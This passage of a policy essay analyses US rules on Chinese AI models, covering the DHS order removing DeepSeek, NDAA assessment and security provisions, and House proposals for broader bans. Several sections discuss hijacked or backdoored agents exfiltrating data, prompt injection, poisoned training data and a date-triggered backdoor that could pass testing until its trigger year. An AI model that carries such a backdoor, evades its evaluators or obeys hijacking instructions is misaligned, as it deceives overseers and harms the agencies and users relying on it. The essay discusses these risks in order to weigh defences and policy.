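Bot Mutiny quotes the order as requiring requests "within 60 days of the issuance of this Order", while Johnson reports that agencies must submit them 60 days in advance. The quoted wording is the better guide, but it is unclear from the notice whether the 60 days run from July 24 or from publication. The deadline would be September 22 in the first case, four weeks before the notice appeared, and December 19 in the second. Agencies may have received the order directly in July, but a supplier that first read about it in October could not have helped its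 customer meet the September deadline.

CAISI may need an exception. It belongs to the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, and tests DeepSeek's models by downloading their weights and running them on its own cloud servers. On a plain reading, the DHS order requires CAISI to remove those weights. Sections 1532 and 6604 both mention research as a reason for an exception. Bot Mutiny doesn't list research among the justifications for an exception to the DHS order, although CAISI could argue that testing Chinese models serves the national interest. If CISA refused the exception, the government would lose its main public source of evidence about how DeepSeek's models behave.

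Agencies removing DeepSeek's products "are encouraged" to monitor network traffic, keep more detailed logs, control the export of data and flag unusual activity. These measures protect data and might also catch a hijacked or backdoored agent that tries to send files out. They would not find a security flaw in code that R1 has already written. An agency that used DeepSeek for programming should also review that code, because deleting the model does not repair it.

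The order exempts national security systems, which include those for classified information, and systems that handle the most closely guarded intelligence. This is partly because the supply-chain statute divides powers so that the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence can issue their own orders. Oddly, the National Park Service would have to delete an isolated copy of R1 that it used to sort letters about campsites, while an intelligence agency could apparently keep the same file on a classified network under Section 6604. A civilian agency outside the intelligence community might also have a national security system that none of the three measures covers.

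### Whether "developed by" covers derivatives

Section 1532 has no phrase like "developed using", so whether it covers a DeepSeek model that someone else has trained further depends on who counts as that model's developer.

One real example is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American company Perplexity fine-tuned to undo its censorship. If the Army runs this model on its own server, DeepSeek receives no prompts. Perplexity could be called the developer because it did the last round of training and released the model under its own name, but so could DeepSeek, because it did nearly all the training.

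How fine-tuning works gives some support to the view that DeepSeek's part still counts. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, a company leaves each original table of weights W alone and trains two much smaller tables, B and A. The model then uses

W′ = W + BA

If W has 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns, it holds 49 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 224,000 numbers, less than half a percent as many. The company can deliver A and B as a separate file alongside DeepSeek's unchanged weights, or add BA to W and deliver a single file. The model gives essentially the same answers either way.

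If the company delivers two files, DeepSeek's original weights are on the Army's server, and Section 1532 clearly requires their removal. It would be strange if merging the files made the same product legal, because a contractor could then avoid the ban with a few minutes of computation.

The statute's wording, however, suggests that it does not cover products that unrelated companies build on DeepSeek's models. Congress explicitly included companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, but did not mention such products. The statute does cover "successor artificial intelligence," but the successor must also be "developed by" DeepSeek. The phrase clearly covers the next version of DeepSeek's own model, but R1 1776 is a successor only in a looser sense. The wording of the DHS order covers third-party products, which shows that such a rule is easy to write, but this is weak evidence of what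 Congress meant because a different part of the government wrote the order months later.

DeepSeek's distilled Llama models, which Meta trained originally and DeepSeek trained last, make it harder to interpret "developer" consistently. If the developer is whoever trained the model last, the distilled Llama models count as DeepSeek's, but R1 1776 counts as Perplexity's. If the developer is whoever did the original training, the Army can keep the distilled Llama models but must delete R1 1776.

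| Test for who developed a model | R1 1776 | DeepSeek's distilled Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trained it last | Not covered | Covered |
| The company that did the original training | Covered | Not covered |
| Any company that trained it | Covered | Covered |

Only the last test covers both, and it applies however small the named developer's share of a model becomes. A Cursor employee said that Moonshot's Kimi model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power spent on Composer 2, and that Cursor's own training made up the rest. If Cursor had started from a DeepSeek model instead, the last test would ban Composer 2, and it would still ban a later version in which DeepSeek's share had fallen to 1%.

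The evidence on behavior doesn't favor a rule based only on who originally trained the model. The distilled Llama that CrowdStrike tested had R1's biases even though its original weights came from California, while Perplexity's fine-tuning weakened R1's censorship. So a company's share of the training is a poor guide to how much of its influence remains, and an agency would learn more by testing the finished model.

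Read most naturally, Section 1532 probably covers the distilled Llama, because DeepSeek made and released it. The section may or may not cover R1 1776. A contractor that wants to use such a model for defense work should first get a written answer or a waiver, because the argument about merged files gives the department a good reason to treat the model as DeepSeek's.

### The two rules applied to the same products

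Most of this argument does not arise under the DHS order. Civilian agencies have to remove R1 1776 because a third party, Perplexity, developed it using a DeepSeek model. They also have to remove the distilled Llama because it is DeepSeek's own product.

| Model on an agency's own server | Section 1532, for the military | DHS order, for civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified R1 | Covered | Covered |
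| American company's fine-tune of R1 | Unclear | Covered |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama or Qwen model | Probably covered | Covered |
| American model trained on R1's answers, with no DeepSeek weights | Probably not covered | Unclear |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Covered only if the Secretary issued guidance against it | Not covered |

Suppose the permit office belongs to the National Park Service, which decides on applications to demonstrate on the National Mall. The office has been running R1 1776 in its basement to summarize letters, and has checked that the summaries mention what happened at Tiananmen Square. Under the DHS order, it has to remove the model or seek an exception. The order's concerns about accounts, servers and prompts don't apply to this copy. Its concern about vulnerabilities might apply, because Perplexity trained the model to remove censorship and there is no reason to think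 this made it more secure.

The office could then install Alibaba's Qwen on the same server without violating the order, and the prompts would still stay in the basement. But Haselhorst and colleagues found political censorship in an earlier Qwen model, so the new summaries might leave out what the vigil commemorates. If the clerks instead switched to Moonshot's app and Moonshot processed the letters in China, the switch would recreate the data risk that most of Mullin's reasons concern. Johnson notes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese model the order names, although Moonshot's and Alibaba's models have also worried national security officials.

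The office would need to check the model's full name. NuSummit Cybersecurity's *Evaluating AI Security* describes tests of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by retraining a small Qwen model. NuSummit, which sells security services, reported weaknesses including prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking. An administrator who approved all Qwen models could easily allow this one, but the order covers it because it is a DeepSeek product.

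### How agencies and suppliers can comply

DeepSeek's own app is fairly easy to find, but Udinmwen (2026) reported in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that third-party products would be hard to track. Cursor's customers did not know at first that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model, and a federal agency would have had no better way to tell.

If an agency has a model's weights, its technicians can compare them with DeepSeek's. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the weights of a model derived from R1 should be much closer to R1's than those of an independently trained model. Heavy retraining makes the match weaker. The comparison can't detect distillation, which copies no weights, and the agency can't run it on a product that it can use only through a supplier's servers. In those cases, the agency has to rely on what the supplier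 tells it.

A standard clause in federal procurement rules bars contractors from providing or using, in their work on a contract, any product that an applicable supply-chain order prohibits, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. Contractors must also check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders during the contract.

The clause leaves the meaning of "use" open. After the Acronis order, National Law Review observed that contractors could only guess what counted as use. If an accounting firm auditing a program for the Education Department uses a DeepSeek-based tool to analyze the department's records, the clause almost certainly applies. It is less clear whether the clause applies if the firm's human resources staff use the tool to schedule the auditors' holidays. Contractors could at least check for Acronis by searching their computers for one company's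 software, but to check for DeepSeek they also have to ask their suppliers which models their products contain, and those suppliers may have to ask their own suppliers.

The order does not ban private businesses or individuals in the United States from using DeepSeek, The Korea Times notes, so companies without federal contracts can continue as before. A hospital in Ohio can run R1 on its own server, and its patients can use the DeepSeek app, even though the app carries the data risks that Mullin described.

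### China's response

On the day the order appeared in the Federal Register, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed "overstretching" the concept of national security and turning technology and trade into political issues. She promised that China would protect the rights and interests of its companies. In her quoted remarks, she did not address whether Chinese authorities could obtain DeepSeek's data or whether its models had security flaws. ABC News reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

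The dispute came about four weeks before the American and Chinese presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen, where AI was expected to be on the agenda. A week earlier, Beijing had proposed its own limits on exporting certain advanced AI models. If those limits covered published weights, American agencies and companies might have fewer new Chinese models to choose from regardless of what Washington decided, though the copies of R1 already on their servers would keep working.

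## Rules and guidance based on testing or on how a model is deployed

Under the DHS order, a National Park Service office must delete R1 1776 even if its clerks have checked the model's summaries, but it can install Qwen without checking anything. Under a rule based on testing, approval of either model would depend on its answers, while under one based on deployment it would depend on who runs the model and what the computer can connect to.

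These approaches suit different threats. A technician can trace where an office's own server sends data, and a contract can specify where a supplier may send it. Behavior is harder to assess because a tester sees only a sample of what a model might do. The US government has ordered much testing since 2025, but what an agency may buy rarely depends on the results.

### CAISI's findings and federal purchases

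The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, told CAISI to study leading Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of their censorship and their agreement with Communist Party talking points. It also told CAISI to look for security weaknesses, foreign influence and possible backdoors in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek two months later.

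These instructions select models by country of origin. The tests measure how the models behave, so they reveal little about what DeepSeek does with the text its users submit. They also can't rule out a backdoor.

The plan is a policy statement and does not make CAISI's findings binding on buyers. CAISI belongs to NIST, which develops standards and has no general power to ban products. The Space Foundation's summary of a Senate hearing on the plan describes the government's guidance on evaluating models as voluntary. A purchasing official can consider a CAISI report when comparing products, and anyone can send one to the council that recommends supply-chain bans. But R1-0528's poor results did not by themselves stop any agency from buying DeepSeek's products. A DHS order did that about ten months later, and published accounts of the order don't mention CAISI's findings on refusals or hijacking.

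A good test result doesn't clear a model either. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI chose for its main test. But according to the House Homeland Security Committee, its developer, Z.ai, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List of organizations subject to export restrictions. The Consolidated Screening List includes the Entity List, so Z.ai is a covered company under Section 1532 regardless of how its models perform.

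In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee recorded a vote of 29 to 0. Under the bill text the committee published (2026), the center's functions would include helping agencies and outside organizations exchange information about AI risks, and the Commerce Secretary could study whether to make the center a separate agency within the department.

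A permanent center could test more models and would be harder for a later administration to close. Buyers still would not have to follow its findings unless another rule required them to. The bill had probably not reached the House floor by mid-September, since *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved by committees over the summer had.

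### The Defense Department's assessment framework

Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 could give test results more weight. It requires the Defense Department to write a common framework for assessing the AI models it uses, whoever made them, and guidelines for evaluating models it might use in the future.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, report that the framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of how a model was developed, and compliance with ethical principles. It must also include security requirements under FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services. FedRAMP mainly addresses data risk because it concerns how well a host protects the data customers send. The testing procedures could detect weak refusals, slant or hijacking if the department decides to test for them.

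The department must base the level of assessment on the risk of a model's final use. A copy of Qwen that sorts letters about parking on an Army base might need only a light check, while the same copy would need much more testing before it summarized intelligence for a commander. Unless a waiver applies, Section 1532's ban on DeepSeek excludes R1 from both jobs, regardless of the difference in risk.

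Passing an assessment would not exempt R1 from that ban. The results could matter more for Qwen, which the Secretary of Defense may restrict but doesn't have to. If the tests showed that Qwen agents were easy to hijack, the Secretary could cite this as a reason to remove them from Defense Department systems.

Section 1533 doesn't set a passing score for tests, such as a limit on how often an agent may obey an attacker. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress also left terms like "governance structures" undefined.

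Some systems may also be exempt from the required assessment. The department must assess every "major" AI system, meaning one with at least 500 users in the department each year. Systems used only for research, development or testing are excluded. A system used only by the 12 clerks in an Army permit office would fall below the threshold, even if the model read thousands of residents' letters. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may also have few users, and it is unclear how far the framework will apply to them.

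The deadlines leave a long gap between buying new models and having a common way to assess them:

| Deadline | Required step |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team that will write the assessment framework |
| Early October 2026 | Update purchasing procedures so that the newest models can enter service quickly |
| June 1, 2027 | Complete the assessment framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Complete assessments of major AI systems |

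The October deadline comes from a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, which gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how the department would coordinate this faster purchasing with the guidelines under Section 1533. A model bought in October 2026 could be in use for more than a year before its assessment is due, and several newer versions might have replaced it by then.

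Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, suspects that the department may apply the framework with less emphasis on safety than Congress's wording suggests. The department wrote in its AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what people want from it.

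Even a careful assessment could miss a date-triggered backdoor like the one in *SilentCall*. If the trigger was the year 2029, the model could pass in January 2028 unless the testers tried future dates. The department would also have to retest a hosted model whenever its operator changed it.

### Security requirements for contractors

Section 1513 of the same act addresses tampering more directly. It requires the Defense Department to develop standards for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI systems, covering data poisoning, adversarial tampering and insider threats. The department must then amend its purchasing rules, or take similar action, to apply the standards to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI.

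These standards would apply to American models as well as Chinese ones, which matters because an outsider can poison any developer's training data. If a contractor fine-tuned Llama on maintenance records for the Navy, the department could require the contractor to check where the records came from, restrict who could edit them and protect the finished weights from replacement. Controls on the server could also protect the Navy's prompts, so the framework could reduce data risk.

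The standards will be less effective against anything already in the weights. If the contractor started with Qwen, it could secure its own fine-tuning but couldn't inspect Alibaba's training data. Alibaba wouldn't have to follow the Pentagon's contract rules just because someone downloaded its model. The contractor could scan the weights for backdoors, but even Microsoft's scanner misses some.

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned examples, so the contractor would also have to test the finished model after every round of fine-tuning.

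The department had to report its progress to Congress by June 16, 2026. Basumallik and colleagues note that the department must weigh the security benefits of the requirements against how much they might slow AI development. Kraus mentions two related provisions: Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy on securing AI models, and Section 6603 directs the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI. Unlike Section 6604, neither provision singles out DeepSeek.

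### Procurement rules on ideological neutrality

Separate federal rules address political slant in the language models that agencies buy, whatever their country of origin. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires these models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to be politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

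The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued a memo in December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, explaining how to apply the principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. They must obtain basic documentation about a model and give users a way to report answers that violate the principles.

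The order also requires contracts to make a supplier pay for removing its model if an agency ends the contract because the supplier broke these terms. The supplier first gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. A biased answer can therefore have a direct legal consequence, unlike a CAISI finding.

Suppose the National Park Service buys a summarizing tool that an American company has built on Qwen, and the tool leaves out what the Tiananmen vigil commemorates. The truthfulness principle seems to cover this, because a summary is a kind of analysis and the omission misleads the official who reads it. The neutrality principle is harder to apply, because the American supplier may not have known about the slant and the Park Service would struggle to prove that Alibaba put it there deliberately.

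The same problem arises with American models whose answers favor Beijing more in Chinese than in English. If the slant comes from their training text, no developer deliberately encoded it, but an inaccurate answer could still violate the truthfulness principle.

OMB's approach depends heavily on suppliers' documents and users' complaints. Documents can help an agency discover a deliberate policy, such as a standing instruction to avoid a subject. They are less useful for finding omissions that the supplier hasn't noticed, and the clerk who reads only a summary won't know to complain about a fact missing from it. The agency would learn more by giving the tool letters on sensitive subjects in several languages and having someone compare the summaries with the originals.

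These rules do little about data or security. A tool that summarized the vigil accurately could satisfy both principles and still send the letter to China. The contract terms also bind only suppliers, so they offer little protection to an office that downloads free weights itself.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, would publicize the risks of Chinese models and promote American alternatives without banning anything. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* gives August 27, 2026 as the date of its introduction in the House. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) lists the bill on the agenda for a subcommittee meeting five days later.

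The subcommittee approved the bill that day, September 1, and sent it to the full committee, according to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026). It does not appear to have advanced since. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would require the Commerce Department to identify what keeps people from using American open models and to work with companies to remove those obstacles. The department would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" and publish the results. The bill lists risks including threats to personal and business data, supply-chain security, inaccuracy, censorship, weak safeguards against misuse, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The bill is unusual in covering both data and behavior so explicitly.

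A useful assessment would need to evaluate DeepSeek's app and its R1 model separately. The department could inspect what data the app collects and test R1's weights on its own computers. If it gave DeepSeek a single overall grade, a hospital with an isolated copy of R1 couldn't tell whether a bad grade came from the app or the model.

According to Evans' summary, the department would compare foreign models with American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. The summary does not list safety. If the department tested only Chinese models for hijacking, readers could easily blame China for a weakness that Llama or gpt-oss shared. The department could avoid this by running the same safety tests on both groups.

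The bill's definition of an American model might also be difficult to apply. A qualified open model must come from "U.S. persons", and models developed or made available by China or entities it controls do not qualify. R1 1776 comes from Perplexity, an American company, but DeepSeek did most of the training behind it. It is unclear from Evans' summary whether the government would promote R1 1776 as American or assess it as Chinese.

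### Separating the app from the weights

Official guidance rarely treats an app, an API and a local copy as separate choices. The Czech warning comes closest, because it covers DeepSeek's app and API but exempts local copies that cannot contact the company. South Australia and Victoria also exempt some local models. By contrast, the two House committees described "low-cost, open-weight, and API-accessible systems" as a single concern when they announced their investigation in April 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026).

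An exemption for local copies addresses data risk but does not require anyone to test the model, so an office that relies on the exemption still has to check the model's summaries and code.

Microsoft has made much the same distinction. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company barred employees from using the DeepSeek app because data could end up in China and Chinese propaganda could influence the answers. Yet Microsoft had been selling access to R1 through its Azure cloud service since January.

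Hosting the model on Azure addresses the first of Smith's concerns because DeepSeek does not receive customers' prompts. It doesn't automatically address the second, because the same weights produce the same slant. Smith told the senators that Microsoft had changed the model to remove harmful side effects, but he did not explain how.

When Microsoft added R1 to Azure, it said the model had undergone red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as well as automated assessments of its behavior and security reviews. Azure also filters harmful content by default. The announcement did not include test results, so customers could not tell from it how often R1 had failed or whether the testers had asked about Tiananmen.

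In April 2025 Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer censored questions and produce less harmful material. Test results for that version would not apply to the ordinary R1 on Azure. Customers need to know which version they are using and whether its filters are on.

### Chinese weights at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The two committees' report of November 2026 is a rare account of how American companies use Chinese model weights. It covers Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

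Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on a service provider's infrastructure in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

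The committees accepted that this arrangement makes customers' data much less likely to go straight to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Alibaba is unlikely to be the host, since Airbnb told the committees that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had paid none of them. But a server's location does not show who operates it, and Alibaba has its own cloud business.

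Airbnb's summaries carry the same behavioral risk as the permit office's, on a much larger scale. Suppose one summary in 1,000 leaves out something important, such as a guest's report of a broken smoke alarm. That would be 250 bad summaries a day. Employees who checked 500 summaries at random would have only about a 39% chance of finding at least one, and would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If the omissions occurred only in complaints about one subject, testing that subject directly would work better.

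The assistant also reads messages from strangers. If it could look up bookings or issue refunds, hosting it in the United States would not stop a guest from hijacking it.

DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company counted 25 Chinese model families that it had approved and put to significant use, meaning that each had cost $5,000 or more to run. This spending threshold is a poor guide to risk, and DoorDash's safety checks should not depend on it, because a small model that costs $500 to run could still read customers' addresses.

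A model family can also include many versions, and DoorDash would need to test the ones it uses. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but replacing one that is embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. If a test found a serious flaw in that model, DoorDash might have to keep it running for months with extra restrictions. It would be safer to do the most thorough testing before building a system around a model.

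Anysphere's customers learned that Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified it, according to Bot Mutiny. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cursor may drop Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Customers would then need to test any replacement, because its country of origin would not show whether Cursor's code had become safer.

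## The arguments for and against one broad ban

Testing every model and inspecting every server takes time, and companies keep adopting Chinese models in the meantime. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party want to keep those models out of sensitive places now, because they come from China. Their joint report of November 20, 2026, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, makes the fullest public case for treating Chinese AI as a single danger, even when it is supplied as a file of weights and no data goes to China.

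The strictest of the committees' 12 recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny, would ban models from Chinese developers in the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, federal systems and work on federal contracts. Waivers for federal use would be narrow. The ban would be much broader than the Homeland Security order, which names only DeepSeek. The National Park Service office that replaced R1 1776 with Qwen would have to remove Qwen as well, or get a waiver. But the ban would not apply to everyone. Airbnb, for example, could keep using Qwen for customer support.

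Supporters of a broad ban argue that nobody can reliably rule out hidden behavior in a model's weights, and that those weights spread into other products under new names. They add that officials cannot supervise how each office runs its copy, and that removing the models later will cost far more than refusing them now. They conclude that it is safer to exclude the models early, based on the developer's country, without trying to separate the service from the weights.

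### Hidden behavior and the developer's country

Scanners miss some backdoors, so the committees are right that a clean test result does not prove a Chinese model safe. But the same is true of American models, and outsiders cannot scan most of the leading ones.

A supporter of the ban can answer that backdoors may be equally hard to find in both countries' models but more common in China's. Suppose one in 100 Chinese models and one in 1,000 American models had a backdoor that no scanner could find. A buyer choosing between two otherwise equal models would cut the risk tenfold by taking the American one. But nobody knows the real rates. The limits of testing are not evidence of how likely a developer is to plant a backdoor, so the argument needs separate evidence of intent.

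The committees offer some evidence of links to the Chinese military. IANS reports that they examined a July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility that required integrating DeepSeek, and a separate military project that called for models from four Chinese developers. These records show that the army wants the models, but not that anyone tampered with the versions Americans download. If anything, a developer that hid sabotage in its public weights would endanger the Chinese army too, unless it gave the army a different copy.

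The amount of caution this uncertainty justifies also depends on what the model is used for. A one-in-100 chance of a backdoor might be tolerable in a model that sorts letters about campsites, but not in one that helps to run a power grid. The uncertainty therefore supports the committees' proposal for critical infrastructure much more strongly than their proposal for every federal system.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls for the same safety tests for all models, whatever their origin. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and a model that failed could not enter the American market. China already requires developers, foreign or domestic, to submit a model to its internet regulator before offering it to the public, though that review enforces content controls. Common tests would remove the charge of unequal treatment,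 but the proposed tests would not detect political slant or show where a service sends its data.

Another Just Security article proposes standards for backdoors, ideological alignment with an adversary, and resistance to jailbreaks and agent hijacking. It predicts that "no Chinese model would come close" to passing. That is probably too confident, since GLM-5.2 did well in CAISI's main hijacking test. The article also says testers can measure the presence of backdoors, but no current scanner is good enough to support a pass mark.

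### Finding the models inside other products

In the foreword to their report, chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar argue that AI will be harder to remove than a radio on a cell tower. Someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and each product carries the original training with no indication of its source.

The downloads leave few records for investigators to trace. Airbnb and DoorDash had no payments to or contracts with Chinese developers, so spending figures would not have revealed that they used Chinese models. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the committees, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading website for open models over the preceding year. That figure doesn't show how many of the models ended up in American products, or how many were downloaded by someone who tried them only once.

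Companies that oppose restrictions concede that modified versions of a model "are difficult to trace or reverse". They do so in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 200 signatories, including DoorDash and CrowdStrike, the security company that found flaws in R1's code.

But an agency cannot remove a model it doesn't know it has. A ban by itself would not have revealed that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model, and it would give a less honest supplier a reason to hide a model's origin. Disclosure has to come before a ban, or at least at the same time.

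The committees' own recommendations include this step, under the heading "Know What Is Running". The committees want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which IANS describes as a way for buyers to identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. A buyer worried about Chinese models could use it to avoid them, and another could use it to find test results for the models in a product.

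The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for enterprise software companies, takes a similar position on this one point. In its *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), chief executive Victoria Espinel asks the government for practical guidance on evaluating a model's provenance and verifying its integrity. But companies could ignore this guidance. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will always neglect security when a cheaper product is available. If he is right, disclosure will have to be compulsory, at least for suppliers to the government.

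To address both threats, the list would need more than developers' names. For the weights, it should give the exact version, the model it came from, and each later round of training, including any teacher model. For the data, it should name every company whose servers receive the prompts. The permit office could not tell from an entry that read only "Qwen" whether its letters stay in the basement or go to Alibaba. Suppliers could also make mistakes or lie, and comparing weights would catch only some of these cases.

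### Checking how each copy runs

One advantage of a broad ban is its simplicity. Suppose 1,000 government offices run Chinese models on servers with no outside connection, and in 2% of those offices each year someone connects a server to an outside network, perhaps to install an update. Twenty offices a year would then have a model that could send data out, and a small inspection team might not find them for months. "No Chinese models" is also easier to explain to staff than "no Chinese models, unless the server meets these conditions".

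Isolation is nevertheless one of the easier things to verify. An inspector can read the firewall rules, try to reach an outside address from the server, and check the traffic logs. Software can repeat the attempt every hour and raise an alarm if it succeeds. A search for backdoors never gives such a definite result. The Czech warning already bases its exemption on isolation, and the Chinese military project that the committees examined also called for its models to run on a network cut off from the internet.

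The House committees themselves accept that American hosting greatly reduces the data risk, which weakens the case for a single rule.

A rule could keep most of the simplicity of a broad ban by prohibiting the models unless an office applies for an exemption and proves that its server is isolated. Officials would then inspect only the applicants. Isolation would not correct a slanted summary or an insecure program, so the exemption should also require tests of the model's output. An office that wants an agent to send email could not meet the isolation requirement, so it would have to choose between tight limits on the agent and a different model.

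### The comparison with Huawei

The chairmen's last premise is that the response to early warnings about other Chinese technology came "far too late." In 2012, the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Phone carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee see the same pattern in drones from the Chinese company DJI, which police departments, farmers and power companies had adopted widely before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

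The comparison accurately describes how such products spread. Each buyer saves money, nobody counts the total, and every new installation adds to the eventual cost. Chinese AI models are also cheap and good enough for most jobs. In the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

The comparison is weaker on removal, because replacing a radio means sending a crew up a tower with new hardware, while replacing a model often means loading a different file, adjusting the instructions and rerunning the tests. DoorDash expected to need no more than six months to replace even its most deeply embedded model. A company that had fine-tuned the old model would have to repeat the training, but it would still have its own data. If removal takes months rather than years, a government loses less by waiting for better evidence.

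DoorDash employs many software engineers, so its estimate may be too optimistic for others. A county hospital that bought a scheduling product with a Chinese model inside would have to wait for the supplier to replace the model, and a supplier that had gone out of business could not do so.

Network equipment, like antivirus software, gives its maker continuing access through updates. Much of the security case against Huawei concerned this access, and that argument applies far better to DeepSeek's app than to DeepSeek's weights.

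A stronger version of the comparison, published in Lawfare, likens open weights to the subsidized equipment with which China entered other countries' telecom markets. The weights cost almost nothing, but running them requires chips, data centers and other expensive components, which Chinese companies also sell. On this account, the danger is greatest for a country that gets both the weights and the infrastructure from Chinese companies. The argument applies to a South African firm that runs DeepSeek's model on Huawei's cloud, but not to DoorDash, which runs the weights without any contract with their developers. A rule for the South African case should cover the cloud contract, since replacing only the model would leave Huawei in place.

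### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

Much of *Beijing's AI Playbook* is about dependence on Chinese technology rather than users' data or the models' behavior. The chairmen believe Beijing is using free models to create that dependence in other countries. They cite a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds and subsidized computing help the developers sustain heavy losses, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

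The terms may already be getting worse. The chairmen report that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developers. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models. In October, Beijing proposed limits on some advanced open-weight models.

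Such limits would hurt users less than limits on fuel or spare parts could. IANS points out that a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. The company would lose access to those newer versions, which matters because older models soon fall behind, but it could keep using the model it has while it chooses another supplier.

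A rule actually based on dependence would focus on how quickly users could switch models. It might require the operators of power grids and hospitals to keep a second model tested and ready, and to rehearse the switch once a year. It could limit how much of a critical service relies on one supplier. The government could also fund alternatives, and the committees do recommend an American open-weight initiative. Such a rule would not require an office to remove an isolated copy of Qwen that it could replace in an afternoon. It would apply equally to an office in Lyon that relied entirely on OpenAI.

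In a Stanford HAI policy brief, Meinhardt and colleagues take the spread of Chinese open-weight models seriously but do not call for excluding them. They write that widespread adoption may change which countries rely on which, and they urge policymakers to base their actions on a detailed understanding of how people use the models. They also write that Chinese government support may not last, which makes the supply less certain.

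### Punishment for distillation

Another motive is to punish Chinese companies for copying American models. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities of exploiting American models, and the administration promised a crackdown. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a more specific accusation in their joint advisory of September 8. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees cite the agencies as assessing that six leading Chinese developers had run distillation campaigns on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. The committee chairmen add that the developers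 used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

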